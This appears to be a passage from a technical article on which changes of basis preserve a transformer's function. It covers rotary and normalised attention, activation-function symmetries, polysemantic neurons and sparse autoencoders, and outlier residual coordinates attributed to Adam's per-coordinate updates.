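We can test this one 2 × 2 block at a time. Let B be the block of Λ′ that sends plane b to plane a, and let α and β be the angles by which planes a and b turn per position. The requirement at distance 1 is R(α)B = B R(β). Any 2 × 2 matrix B has a unique form C + D, where C is a multiple of a rotation and D is a multiple of a reflection. C commutes with rotations, while D reverses them, so that D R(β) = R(−β)D. Multiplying the requirement by R(−β) on the right therefore gives

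R(α − β)C + R(α + β)D = C + D.

Since the split is unique, R(α − β)C = C and R(α + β)D = D. A rotation leaves C unchanged only if C is zero or the angle is a whole number of full turns, and the same holds for D. In the usual rotary design, all the angles differ and lie between 0 and 1 radian per position, so blocks between different planes must be zero. Within one plane, α − β is zero, so C is unrestricted, but α + β is not a whole number of full turns, so D must be zero.

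So the only permitted changes rotate and rescale each plane separately. Multiplying the keys in a plane by s requires dividing the queries there by s, and both must rotate by the same angle. That leaves two free numbers per plane, or 64 for a 64-dimensional head, compared with 4,096 without rotary encoding. Tran and colleagues prove that, under conditions like those for ordinary heads, the query-key space has no other symmetries.

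Rotary attention has a smaller symmetry group than ordinary attention, so the same number of weights describes a family of functions with more dimensions. But this larger family doesn't contain the ordinary one. An ordinary head with a nonzero W_QK can apply the same scores at every distance, which a rotary head can't do if all its planes turn. This contradicts Tran and colleagues' conclusion that rotary attention can represent a strictly larger class of functions.

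Rotary encoding thus privileges planes but no axes within them. Each plane's contribution to the score is the length of the query's part in that plane, times the length of the key's part, times the cosine of an angle that changes with the distance between the two tokens. This contribution is the same in every permitted basis, but the length of the key's part alone depends on the arbitrary scale s.

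Some methods nevertheless rely on such lengths. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Suppose one key has length 1 in the first plane and nothing in the second, while another has the same first part plus a part of length 1 in the second plane. Their cosine is 0.71. Dividing all keys in the second plane by 10 and multiplying the queries there by 10 changes no score, but it raises the cosine to 0.995. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that KeyDiff could therefore discard different keys in two models that compute the same function. It proposes measuring the difference between two keys by

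(k_1 − k_2)ᵀ E[qqᵀ] (k_1 − k_2),

where E is the average over the model's queries. This is the average squared change in score when one key replaces the other, and it doesn't depend on the basis. The objection concerns the explanation for KeyDiff, not whether the method works well on existing models.

Trained models use the planes unequally, although all of them are available to every rotary head. Barbero and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go!*, found that Gemma 7B generally uses the slowest planes most, and they suspect these carry semantic information. It uses the fastest planes to build attention patterns based on position. Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, found very large entries concentrated in particular regions of queries and keys but not in values, and traced them to rotary encoding.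 This fits the architecture, since rotary encoding doesn't act on values. But showing that a plane matters to the computation requires considering queries and keys together, because either can be made larger by making the other smaller.

### Normalised, shared and biased queries and keys

Other changes to the attention head also affect which matrices are permitted, but in all the designs below, the value-space matrix N can still be any invertible matrix.

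| Query-key design | Permitted changes |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Any invertible M for queries, with M⁻ᵀ for keys |
| Rotary encoding | A rotation and a scale for each plane |
| Query-key normalisation, without gains | One rotation or reflection for both queries and keys |
| Query-key normalisation and rotary encoding, without gains | A rotation for each plane |

Query-key normalisation applies RMSNorm to each head's queries and keys before the dot product. Without gains, a 64-dimensional vector then has length 8, and the score after division by 8 is eight times the cosine between query and key. General invertible matrices change cosines, so they fail the test. Lengths before normalisation no longer matter, but angles still do, including those between two keys. To determine the attention pattern, we therefore need W_QᵀW_Q and W_KᵀW_K as well as W_QK, because they give the lengths by which the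 model divides.

Gains on the normalised queries and keys can privilege individual axes. In a pre-norm residual stream, the next reading matrix can absorb the gains, but there is no weight matrix between these gains and the dot product. Suppose the combined gains are (2, 1). A query and key that both equal (1, 0) then score 2, and a pair that both equal (0, 1) score 1. If we rotate all four vectors by 45 degrees, both pairs score 1.5, and their scores would still be equal if we changed the gains. If all the combined gains differ in size, the only rotations or reflections that can preserve the scores are those that reorder the coordinates, along with their gains, or flip their signs. With rotary encoding and unequal gains within a plane, we can rotate that plane only by quarter turns.

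In many models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. If M⁻ᵀ changes the shared keys, every query head in the group must use the same M. Similarly, if N changes the shared values, every W_O in the group must use the same N⁻¹. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads thus has 8 independent choices of value basis instead of 32. Within a group, the fifth value coordinate means the same thing for every head, but that meaning still depends on the shared basis.

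*GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing models at lower precision, uses this freedom to look for value axes that reduce outliers, learning one rotation for each key-value head. It does not learn query-key rotations because rotary encoding permits only one angle per plane, which is too few to help much.

Biases behave differently for queries, keys and values. In a GPT-2 head, the score with biases is

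(W_Q x_i + b_Q)ᵀ(W_K x_j + b_K) = x_iᵀW_QK x_j + b_QᵀW_K x_j + x_iᵀW_Qᵀb_K + b_Qᵀb_K.

The last two terms don't depend on j, so they add the same constant to every score for query i, which doesn't change the softmax output. GPT-2 small's 9,216 key biases therefore have no effect on the model's output. The query bias does affect it, because b_QᵀW_K x_j raises or lowers key j's score for every query. The attention weights sum to 1, so the value bias adds only a constant, W_O b_V, which the layer's output bias can include.

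Key biases can matter in a rotary head if the model adds them before the rotation. The third term then becomes x_iᵀW_Qᵀ R_{j−i} b_K, which depends on j and no longer cancels.

A trained query bias doesn't single out a fixed direction in the query-key space, because a change of basis that replaces W_Q by M W_Q also replaces b_Q by M b_Q. The bias's coordinates therefore have no definite meaning, unlike its dot product with a key, which stays the same when the keys are transformed to match.

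### Breaking the symmetry on purpose

If the biases are fixed numbers instead of trainable weights, they can't move with the axes. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) tests this idea as a way to improve Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), an optimiser that treats training as frictionless motion through the space of weights. The model's total energy stays the same, and it slows down as the loss falls because its simulated mass increases.

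Rotating a head's queries and keys together doesn't change the loss, and neither does the corresponding rotation of values and W_O. In GPT-2 small, these rotations account for 580,608 dimensions, or about 0.5% of the parameters. Silverstein and colleagues argue that the rotations still hinder energy-conserving descent (ECD), because motion along these directions persists, just as a spinning object keeps its angular momentum, and uses energy that could otherwise reduce the loss.

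Random query and value biases were added to break the symmetry. They changed with every training batch because a fixed bias would still permit rotations around its direction. The query biases had a mean of 0.5 in every coordinate, with a standard deviation that rose from 0.05 to 0.15 across the 64 coordinates. At inference, the model used the mean biases.

Silverstein and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models on 500 million tokens with four optimisers. The MLP layers used PReLU, a version of ReLU with a trainable slope for negative inputs. The best validation losses from two random seeds were:

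| Optimiser | Ordinary attention | Random query and value biases |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |

ECD improved most and came close to SOAP, which needs more memory. In a related set-up with a mean value bias of 0.5, ECD's average loss over four seeds fell from 3.88 to 3.39. AdamW got worse. Silverstein and colleagues note that AdamW, unlike the other three optimisers, doesn't even approximately respect the rotational symmetry. It therefore had less to gain from breaking the symmetry, though this doesn't explain why the biases made AdamW worse.

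The improvement nearly disappeared when GELU, the activation that GPT-2 normally uses, replaced PReLU. ECD then reached 3.17 with ordinary attention, better than any model in the table, and the biases improved this by only 0.03 on average over three seeds. So the large effect of the biases depended on a weaker activation function. Results on logic puzzles were also inconclusive, with a mean gain of 4.8 percentage points and a standard deviation of 8.8 across 12 comparisons.

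The experiment gives clearer evidence that models can learn to use an imposed direction. Silverstein and colleagues calculated the cosine between the mean query bias and the key each vocabulary token would produce, then selected the 15 most aligned tokens for each head. The average cosine was 0.73 in ECD models with the biases and 0.49 in ordinary ones. In one head of the first layer, the most aligned tokens included "Considering", "Given" and "Nonetheless", while the least aligned were word fragments such as "oll" and "ux". Across 12 models, the heads consistently favoured words that begin sentences.

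These measurements used only token embeddings, so they describe the first layer best. In later layers, keys also depend on the outputs of earlier layers. The direction of a trained query bias also has a measurable role, favouring or suppressing keys in the same way as the imposed direction, as GPT-2's attention sinks illustrate. With fixed biases, however, a researcher knows the direction before training, and it has the same coordinates in every head.

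François and Ravera propose the opposite approach. They worry that an imposed direction could obscure the relations a model has learned, so they suggest formulating attention and its training in terms of W_QK and W_OV, which don't depend on the arbitrary axes. They work out the mathematics but don't test whether models would train faster or perform better.

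## Neuron space: how the activation function fixes the axes

Unlike an attention head, an MLP layer treats its hidden coordinates one at a time. In GPT-2 small, it reads z = W_in x from the normalised stream x (ignoring biases), applies GELU to each of the 3,072 coordinates, so that h_k = GELU(z_k), and writes

W_out h = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + … + h_3072 w_3072

to the stream, where w_k is column k of W_out. The vectors z and h both lie in neuron space, and neuron k is axis k. No other layer adds anything to this space, so an engineer can choose a change of axes for each MLP layer independently.

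### A rotation that no later matrix can undo

Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons and uses ReLU. Rotating z = (1, −1) anticlockwise by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. If ReLU comes first, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and the rotation then gives (0.71, 0.71). So rotation and ReLU don't commute.

This alone doesn't rule out the rotation, because the substitution test allows any matrix after the ReLU. Adding a second vector, (0, −2), does rule it out. Without the rotation, ReLU maps (1, −1) to (1, 0) and (0, −2) to (0, 0). With the rotation, (0, −2) becomes (1.41, −1.41), which ReLU maps to (1.41, 0), the same output as for (1, −1). The next matrix then receives the same input for both vectors, so it can't restore the difference between them.

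### Which changes each activation function permits

Godfrey and colleagues call the set of permitted matrices the intertwiner group of the activation function σ. They prove that if the graph of σ is not a straight line and σ is differentiable at all but finitely many points, every permitted matrix M has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column. Such a matrix can only reorder and rescale the neurons.

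The proof starts from the condition σ(Mv) = Bσ(v), where B is the matrix that the next layer has to undo. Differentiating output i with respect to v_j gives

σ′((Mv)_i) M_ij = B_ij σ′(v_j).

Suppose row i of M had two non-zero entries, M_ij and M_ik. We can hold v_j at a value where the slope σ′(v_j) is not zero and vary v_k. The right side stays the same, while (Mv)_i on the left takes every real value. The slope of σ would then be the same everywhere, so σ would be a straight line after all. So each row has only one non-zero entry, and since M is invertible, these entries lie in different columns.

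The remaining step is to find the factors λ for which some constant μ gives σ(λz) = μσ(z) for every z. For ReLU, every positive λ works, with μ = λ. For GELU, doubling an input of 1 changes the output from 0.84 to 1.95, a factor of 2.3, but doubling an input of −1 changes it from −0.16 to −0.05, a factor of 0.3, so no single μ fits both. Godfrey and colleagues prove that only λ = 1 works for GELU, so the only freedom left is reordering the neurons.

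GELU closely resembles ReLU for large inputs, so assuming that a GELU neuron can be rescaled like a ReLU neuron causes only a moderate error. For normally distributed inputs and a large scaling factor λ, Godfrey and colleagues estimate the typical error at about 0.13λ, roughly a fifth of the typical output.

The group determines whether the axes are fixed, but not how strongly training will favour them. For example, Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope, usually small, instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of 0.99, the function is almost linear, yet its group is the same as ReLU's. With a slope of exactly 1, the function is the identity and the group contains every invertible matrix.

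Because ReLU neurons can be rescaled, their activations alone also don't establish which neuron matters more. If one neuron has an activation of 50 and a column of length 0.1, and another has an activation of 5 and a column of length 1, both write a vector of length 5. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues rescaled each ReLU neuron so that its largest input weight was 1 before drawing any diagrams.

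### Gated layers

Many recent models, including the Llama family, replace GPT-2's design with a gated layer, usually SwiGLU. It has two input matrices and computes

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x),

where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) is a smooth function similar to GELU. W_out then writes h to the stream as before.

The permitted changes follow from an argument much like the one above. Let g = W_gate x and u = W_up x. The test covers all weights, so g and u can take any values. If an engineer replaces g with Mg and u with Nu, some matrix B must satisfy

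SiLU(Mg) ⊙ Nu = B(SiLU(g) ⊙ u)

for every g and u. Both sides are linear in u, so we can compare the coefficients of u_j in coordinate i:

SiLU((Mg)_i) N_ij = B_ij SiLU(g_j).

N is invertible, so row i has at least one non-zero entry, say N_ij. The right side depends on no coordinate of g except g_j, so neither does (Mg)_i, and M_ij is the only non-zero entry in row i of M. If row i of N had a second non-zero entry N_ik, the same argument would make M_ik the only non-zero entry in row i of M, which is a contradiction. So N_ij is the only non-zero entry in row i of N, and M and N reorder the neurons in the same way.

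Like a GELU neuron's input, the gate's input cannot be rescaled, because doubling it multiplies SiLU's output by 2.4 when the input is 1 but by 0.9 when it is −1. The ungated branch u can be multiplied by any non-zero factor, because dividing the neuron's column of W_out by the same factor cancels it. For example, a neuron with g = 2 and u = 3 has activation SiLU(2) × 3 = 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Changing the sign of its row in W_up makes the activation −5.28, and changing the sign of its column in W_out restores the original output. Whether a SwiGLU neuron responds to something with a positive or a negative activation is therefore arbitrary.

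The argument for reordering uses only the fact that SiLU is not constant, so it also holds if we remove SiLU and multiply two linear branches coordinate by coordinate. This multiplication is enough to privilege the axes.

| Hidden layer | Permitted changes | What is arbitrary about one neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any invertible matrix | Everything |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU | Reordering, positive factors | Its size |
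| GELU or SiLU | Reordering | Nothing |
| SwiGLU | The same reordering in both branches, non-zero factors on the ungated branch | Its size and sign |
| Two linear branches multiplied together | The same reordering in both branches, non-zero factors on either branch, exchanging a neuron's two branches | Its size and sign |

### One neuron, several features

Privileged axes give each neuron a definite identity, but a neuron may still respond to several unrelated features. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that represents a single feature monosemantic.

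In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with and without an activation function in the hidden layer. Each network compresses a list of synthetic features x into a smaller hidden vector h and tries to reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In the linear version, h = Wx, and any rotation of W works equally well. This made the entries of W hard to interpret, so they studied WᵀW instead, which rotations don't change. When they trained the version with h = ReLU(Wx) on the same data, they could read W directly, and many neurons represented just one feature.

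Copying a list requires no nonlinear step, so the activation function doesn't help with it. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained other networks to output the absolute value of each feature. This needs two ReLU neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, a network learned this arrangement. With 100 features and 40 neurons, features shared neurons when they were rare, as they do when a network only copies its inputs.

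Some neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with smaller weights. The primary feature causes almost all of the strongest activations in a neuron like this, but the neuron's weaker activations can have many causes. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would mistake the neuron for a monosemantic one.

Other neurons could be understood only in combination. Suppose a neuron computes h = ReLU(2a − ½b) and adds ½h to the output for |a| and 2h to the output for |b|. If a = 0 and b = −1, then h = ½, so the neuron correctly adds 1 to the output for |b| but also wrongly adds ¼ to the output for |a|. If a = 1 and b = 0, then h = 2, so it correctly adds 1 to the output for |a| but wrongly adds 4 to the output for |b|. In the second case, the trained network used another neuron to subtract a large amount from the output for |b|, making it negative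 so that a final ReLU set it to zero.

Large language models have many polysemantic neurons too. One neuron in a small language model, for example, was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### Why superposition defeats alignment

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the model needs six features. If every feature had its own neuron, two features would be left out. But there are six ways to choose two neurons out of four, so the model can assign a different pair to each feature. When the feature for neurons 1 and 2 is active, the hidden vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). A later neuron that computes

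ReLU(h_1 + h_2 − 1)

outputs 1 for this feature and 0 for each of the other five. All six features are now available, but every neuron responds to three of them.

This arrangement can fail when two features are active at once. If the feature for neurons 1 and 2 is active along with the feature for neurons 3 and 4, the neurons output (1, 1, 1, 1), and all six later neurons then output 1. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active on only 0.15% of inputs, while leaving out two features would cause errors on about 2%. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active on 89% of inputs, and assigning features to pairs of neurons is a poor choice.

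The activation function encourages features to align with neurons, because a feature with its own neuron suffers no interference from other features. Superposition creates a competing pressure for features to share neurons, which grows stronger as the features become rarer.

### Does the activation function cause the alignment?

Bird's networks also show that an activation function can affect the vectors that enter it. Their activations gathered around the 48 directions of a modified tanh, even though the layer Bird measured came before any activation function. The function could not have pushed that layer's output towards those directions directly, so training must have changed the earlier weights to suit the tanh that came later.

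Bird then tested what happens without any special directions. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, one set of networks applies tanh to each coordinate, while the other applies it only to the vector's length:

f(v) = tanh(|v|) v / |v|.

The two functions agree on the axes, where both map (2, 0) to (0.96, 0), for example. They differ elsewhere. The ordinary tanh maps (1, 1) to (0.76, 0.76), while the second function maps it to (0.63, 0.63). The second function commutes with every rotation because rotations don't change lengths.

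Bird trained five networks of each kind to reproduce small colour photographs through a layer of 18 neurons. He then counted how often an activation lay close to the plane of two axes, across all pairs of axes. The count was typically about 2,000 before training and stayed near that level in the networks with the rotation-friendly function. With the ordinary tanh, it rose to about 200,000. Two versions of leaky ReLU showed a similar contrast.

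With the ordinary tanh, activations formed narrow clusters, but these were not always on an axis. Some lay on the diagonals between axes, where two neurons are equally active, and one network had clusters only there. So the activation function can determine where activations cluster without each cluster having its own neuron. Some of the deeper networks with the rotation-friendly function also formed clusters, generally at angles unrelated to the axes.

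Preliminary results also link this clustering to higher reconstruction error, so it may not benefit the network. Bird used plain training methods and no normalisation to isolate the effect of the activation function, but language models have other components that may favour particular directions.

### An activation function designed for alignment

A more direct test on language models is to change the activation function and see whether their neurons become easier to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function they call SoLU:

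SoLU(z)_k = z_k e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight, so large values suppress small ones. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature therefore keeps most of its strength if it is concentrated on one neuron but loses much of it if it is spread over several.

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, which fits the idea that it is useful for features to share neurons. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU removed this penalty. Models with up to about 50 billion parameters then matched ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

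Elhage and colleagues examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron looking at text on which it was strongly active, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without.

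With 60 neurons per model, a difference of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. The increase in the smaller models is much too large for chance to explain, but SoLU may not be the only cause. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm and no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

Some neurons in SoLU models were very specific. Three responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, a neuron responded to text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Multiplying its column of W_out by W_U showed that the neuron raised the logits of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words. This check is useful because it uses the weights rather than the texts that suggested the explanation.

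But the added LayerNorm can restore the features that SoLU suppresses. SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0). Without gains and biases, LayerNorm turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature spread over two neurons can therefore look weak before LayerNorm and still have its full effect on the next matrix.

Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found far more unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it, especially among the weaker activations. This evidence is informal because he knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which came from after.

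They later became more pessimistic about the rating method as well, because a neuron that is monosemantic when strongly active may not be monosemantic in general. This helps explain why their figure for ordinary models was 35%, while GPT-4 produced good explanations for only 1.7% of GPT-2 neurons. GPT-4's explanations had to account for variation across all activations, not just the strongest ones.

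### Replacing neurons with a learned dictionary

If features share neurons, we can look for their directions after training. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expands the neuron activations h into a longer list of features f and then reconstructs h:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_i, where λ sets the strength of the penalty on active features. Each column of W_dec is a direction in neuron space, and the columns form a dictionary that can have many more entries than there are neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

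In the four-neuron example, the ideal dictionary has six columns, including (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). It represents the activation vector (1, 1, 0, 0) with a single feature. But (1, 1, 1, 1) could be the sum of any of three pairs of features, all with the same penalty, so assuming that few features are active doesn't always determine which ones are active.

The dictionary can also depend on the arbitrary scale of ReLU neurons. Multiplying one neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its column of W_out by 10 doesn't change the function the model computes. But an error of a given proportion in that neuron now adds 100 times as much to the autoencoder's loss, so training may produce a different dictionary. GELU neurons have a fixed scale, but the loss still doesn't weight errors by how much each neuron writes to the residual stream.

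A transcoder avoids this problem by reconstructing the MLP layer's output from its input. The layer reads its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to the stream, so reordering or rescaling the neurons changes neither the input nor the output. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the squared reconstruction error. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders in 2024 to approximate the computation of MLP layers with rarely active features.

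The two methods also differ in what they explain. A sparse autoencoder describes the neurons' activations, but the original neurons still have to compute them. A transcoder replaces the neurons with a wider layer, in which each feature has its own row for reading the stream and its own column for writing to it. Researchers can then calculate virtual weights between features, as Turner and colleagues did for their one-layer model. But a transcoder only approximates the layer, so an explanation based on it can miss part of what the model does.

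### Are neurons still a useful unit?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, which revives the case for studying neurons directly. They used gradients to estimate which neurons affect the model's output on a given task. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

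Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented individual steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the answer. Their method needs no extra training, whereas a dictionary has to be trained for each layer after someone chooses its size and penalty. Neurons also account for the layer's output exactly.

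But a small circuit doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic. In the four-neuron example, if a test contains only texts in which the feature for neurons 1 and 2 is either active or absent, those two neurons explain the behaviour completely, even though each also responds to two other features that never occur in the test. Arora and colleagues' result is good evidence that neurons are useful for explaining a particular behaviour, but weaker evidence that a neuron has the same meaning in all texts.

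Other researchers still prefer learned features. Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features and found thousands of these circuits without specifying the behaviours in advance. Turner and colleagues also chose a transcoder over single neurons, although it didn't give a simple account of their model.

Part of the disagreement is about whether polysemantic neurons respond to unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues considered a neuron that responds to cat heads, cat paws and the fronts of cars. They thought the network had probably grouped unrelated features, but they couldn't rule out that the features have something in common. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Cammarata (2026) proposes that much apparent polysemanticity comes from recursive generalisation across related patterns. If so,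 some neurons have a coherent meaning that isn't obvious from a list of examples.

The same paper cites work on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in which short descriptions of neurons predicted their strong activations. Predicting weaker activations would be a harder test, because a polysemantic neuron's secondary features are most likely to appear there.

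## Axes that training creates in the residual stream

In trained models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest. The architecture of a pre-norm model doesn't explain this, because the axes of its residual stream are arbitrary, unlike those of a neuron space. A feature of strength 20 along a random direction in 768 dimensions would change a typical coordinate by only about 20/√768 ≈ 0.7.

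### Outlier coordinates

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, studied these outlier coordinates because they interfered with running large models in 8-bit arithmetic. They looked for coordinates that reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of positions. In smaller models, values up to 20 times larger than in other coordinates appeared in about a quarter of the layers. At around 6.7 billion parameters, they appeared in every layer and affected about 75% of positions. At that size, a single text contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same 6 coordinates.

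Setting the outlier coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while removing the same number of random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%. The trained models depended on the outliers, but this doesn't prove that the outliers store information. They also contribute to the root mean square that every normalisation layer divides by, so deleting them makes all the other coordinates larger after normalisation.

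*BERT Busters* (2021) had already reported outlier coordinates in BERT, an older post-norm transformer. In a BERT model with 512 coordinates, the normalisation gains and biases began to drift from their starting values after about 50,000 training steps, and one coordinate ended up with both an extreme gain and an extreme bias. Gains can privilege axes in a post-norm model, so outliers are less surprising there than in a pre-norm model.

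### What kurtosis can detect

Any fixed threshold, such as 6, depends on the scale of a model's activations. In their 2023 study of the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues therefore also used kurtosis. For one vector with coordinates x_1, …, x_d and mean μ, it is

kurtosis = (1/d) Σ (x_i − μ)⁴ / [(1/d) Σ (x_i − μ)²]².

Suppose every feature has a random direction. A standard way to generate one is to draw each coordinate independently from the same bell curve and rescale the vector to length 1, which works because rotating a cloud of such points doesn't change its distribution. Multiplying bell-curve values by a feature's strength gives another bell curve, and so does adding several of them together. The coordinates of the activation vector should therefore look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3.

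A single outlier can raise the kurtosis far above 3. Suppose 999 coordinates come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and one more coordinate equals 20. The average square is about 1.4 and the average fourth power is about 163, so the kurtosis is about 163/1.4² ≈ 83. A random rotation spreads the outlier over all 1,000 coordinates and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. So if the kurtosis is far above 3 for many tokens, the stored axes are very unlikely to be arbitrary.

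But a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that the axes are arbitrary. If each feature lay exactly on its own axis and the features' strengths all followed the same normal distribution, the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice because they expect many features to be rarely active. Kurtosis can also be below 3. The vector (1, −1, 1, −1) has a kurtosis of 1 because its coordinates all have the same size. Such a vector lies on a diagonal between the axes, as some of Bird's clusters did, so its position is also related to the axes.

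Papers measure kurtosis differently, so their values are not always comparable. Many report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) calculate each coordinate's root mean square over many inputs, then divide the mean fourth power of these values by the square of their mean square. Their measure is 1 when all coordinates have the same root mean square and d, the number of coordinates, when only one is nonzero.

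### Eliminating possible causes

Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation.

They suspected LayerNorm first, so they replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates and therefore permits every rotation. The new model performed just as well, and its outliers were at least as extreme. So outliers require neither mean subtraction nor separate gains.

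Another suggested explanation was finite precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the trained model's residual stream and adjusted all the matrices to match. The loss increased slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between training runs with different random initial weights, so the trained model doesn't need its original axes for numerical accuracy.

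Precision could still matter during training, when the computer also has to calculate gradients. They therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream:

- In the shared-rotation model, every layer reads and writes through the same rotation. All the layers compute on one set of axes, while the stream stores its values on another.
- In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers use the same axes.

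Each rotation is next to a trainable matrix that could absorb it, so both models can express the same functions as an ordinary transformer. Both reached essentially the same loss as the original, and the kurtosis of their stored streams was almost exactly 3. A transformer therefore doesn't need outlier coordinates to perform well.

When Elhage and colleagues rotated the shared-rotation model's stream into the axes on which its layers computed, the outliers reappeared and were about as common as in the original model. If storing the stream in finite precision had caused the outliers, they should have lined up with the stream's own axes instead. In the independent-rotations model, the vectors entering the MLP layers had only slightly more extreme values than a bell curve, mostly in early layers. A single layer seems to have a small effect on its own axes, and the large outliers appear only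 when many layers share the same axes.

Elhage and colleagues considered the optimiser the most likely remaining explanation for the privileged axes. Adam, the usual algorithm for training transformers, rescales the update to each weight separately, so it treats the axes on which the weights are stored differently from other directions. Their conclusion was provisional because they had reached it by elimination and had not trained a model with a different optimiser. They acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute.

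### Why Adam's steps depend on the axes

The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square, and changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after a standard correction for the averages starting at zero, m equals the gradient g and √v equals |g|. The step is then almost exactly −η for a positive gradient and +η for a negative one, however large the gradient is.

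A model with two weights and the loss 5w₁ has the gradient (5, 0). With a learning rate of η = 0.1, gradient descent changes the weights by (−0.5, 0) and Adam changes them by (−0.1, 0).

On rotated axes, the same weights have coordinates u₁ = 0.6w₁ − 0.8w₂ and u₂ = 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂. The loss becomes 3u₁ + 4u₂, and its gradient is (3, 4). Gradient descent changes (u₁, u₂) by (−0.3, −0.4), which is (−0.5, 0) in the original coordinates, the same step as before. Adam changes both new coordinates by −0.1, which is (−0.14, 0.02) in the original coordinates. This step differs in length and direction from Adam's earlier one, and it changes w₂, which has no effect on the loss.

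Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the difference to the squaring of each gradient entry, which doesn't commute with rotation. Adam's update commutes with reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs, but not with other rotations. Singh also proves that no update rule that applies a nonlinear function separately to each gradient entry can commute with every rotation. Adam's update would commute with every rotation if it used one average squared gradient for all the weights.

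Singh tested this inside attention heads. He trained pairs of models that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated queries and keys. Under gradient descent, each pair stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, the two models diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as much as two Adam runs that differed only by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, their W_QK matrices differed by 56% of their size. The choice of axes can also affect what a model learns under Adam. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) found that even a small rotation of the data could make Adam learn a worse decision boundary than gradient descent.

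These results show that Adam can create special axes, but they don't explain why activations become extreme on a few of them. In the two-weight example, Adam's first step on the rotated axes changed both coordinates equally, so it moved diagonally. Outliers must therefore come from how such steps accumulate over training.

### Training without Adam

In 2024, two researchers trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Momentum makes each step also depend on a running average of earlier gradients. It doesn't make SGD depend on the axes, because averaging commutes with rotation.

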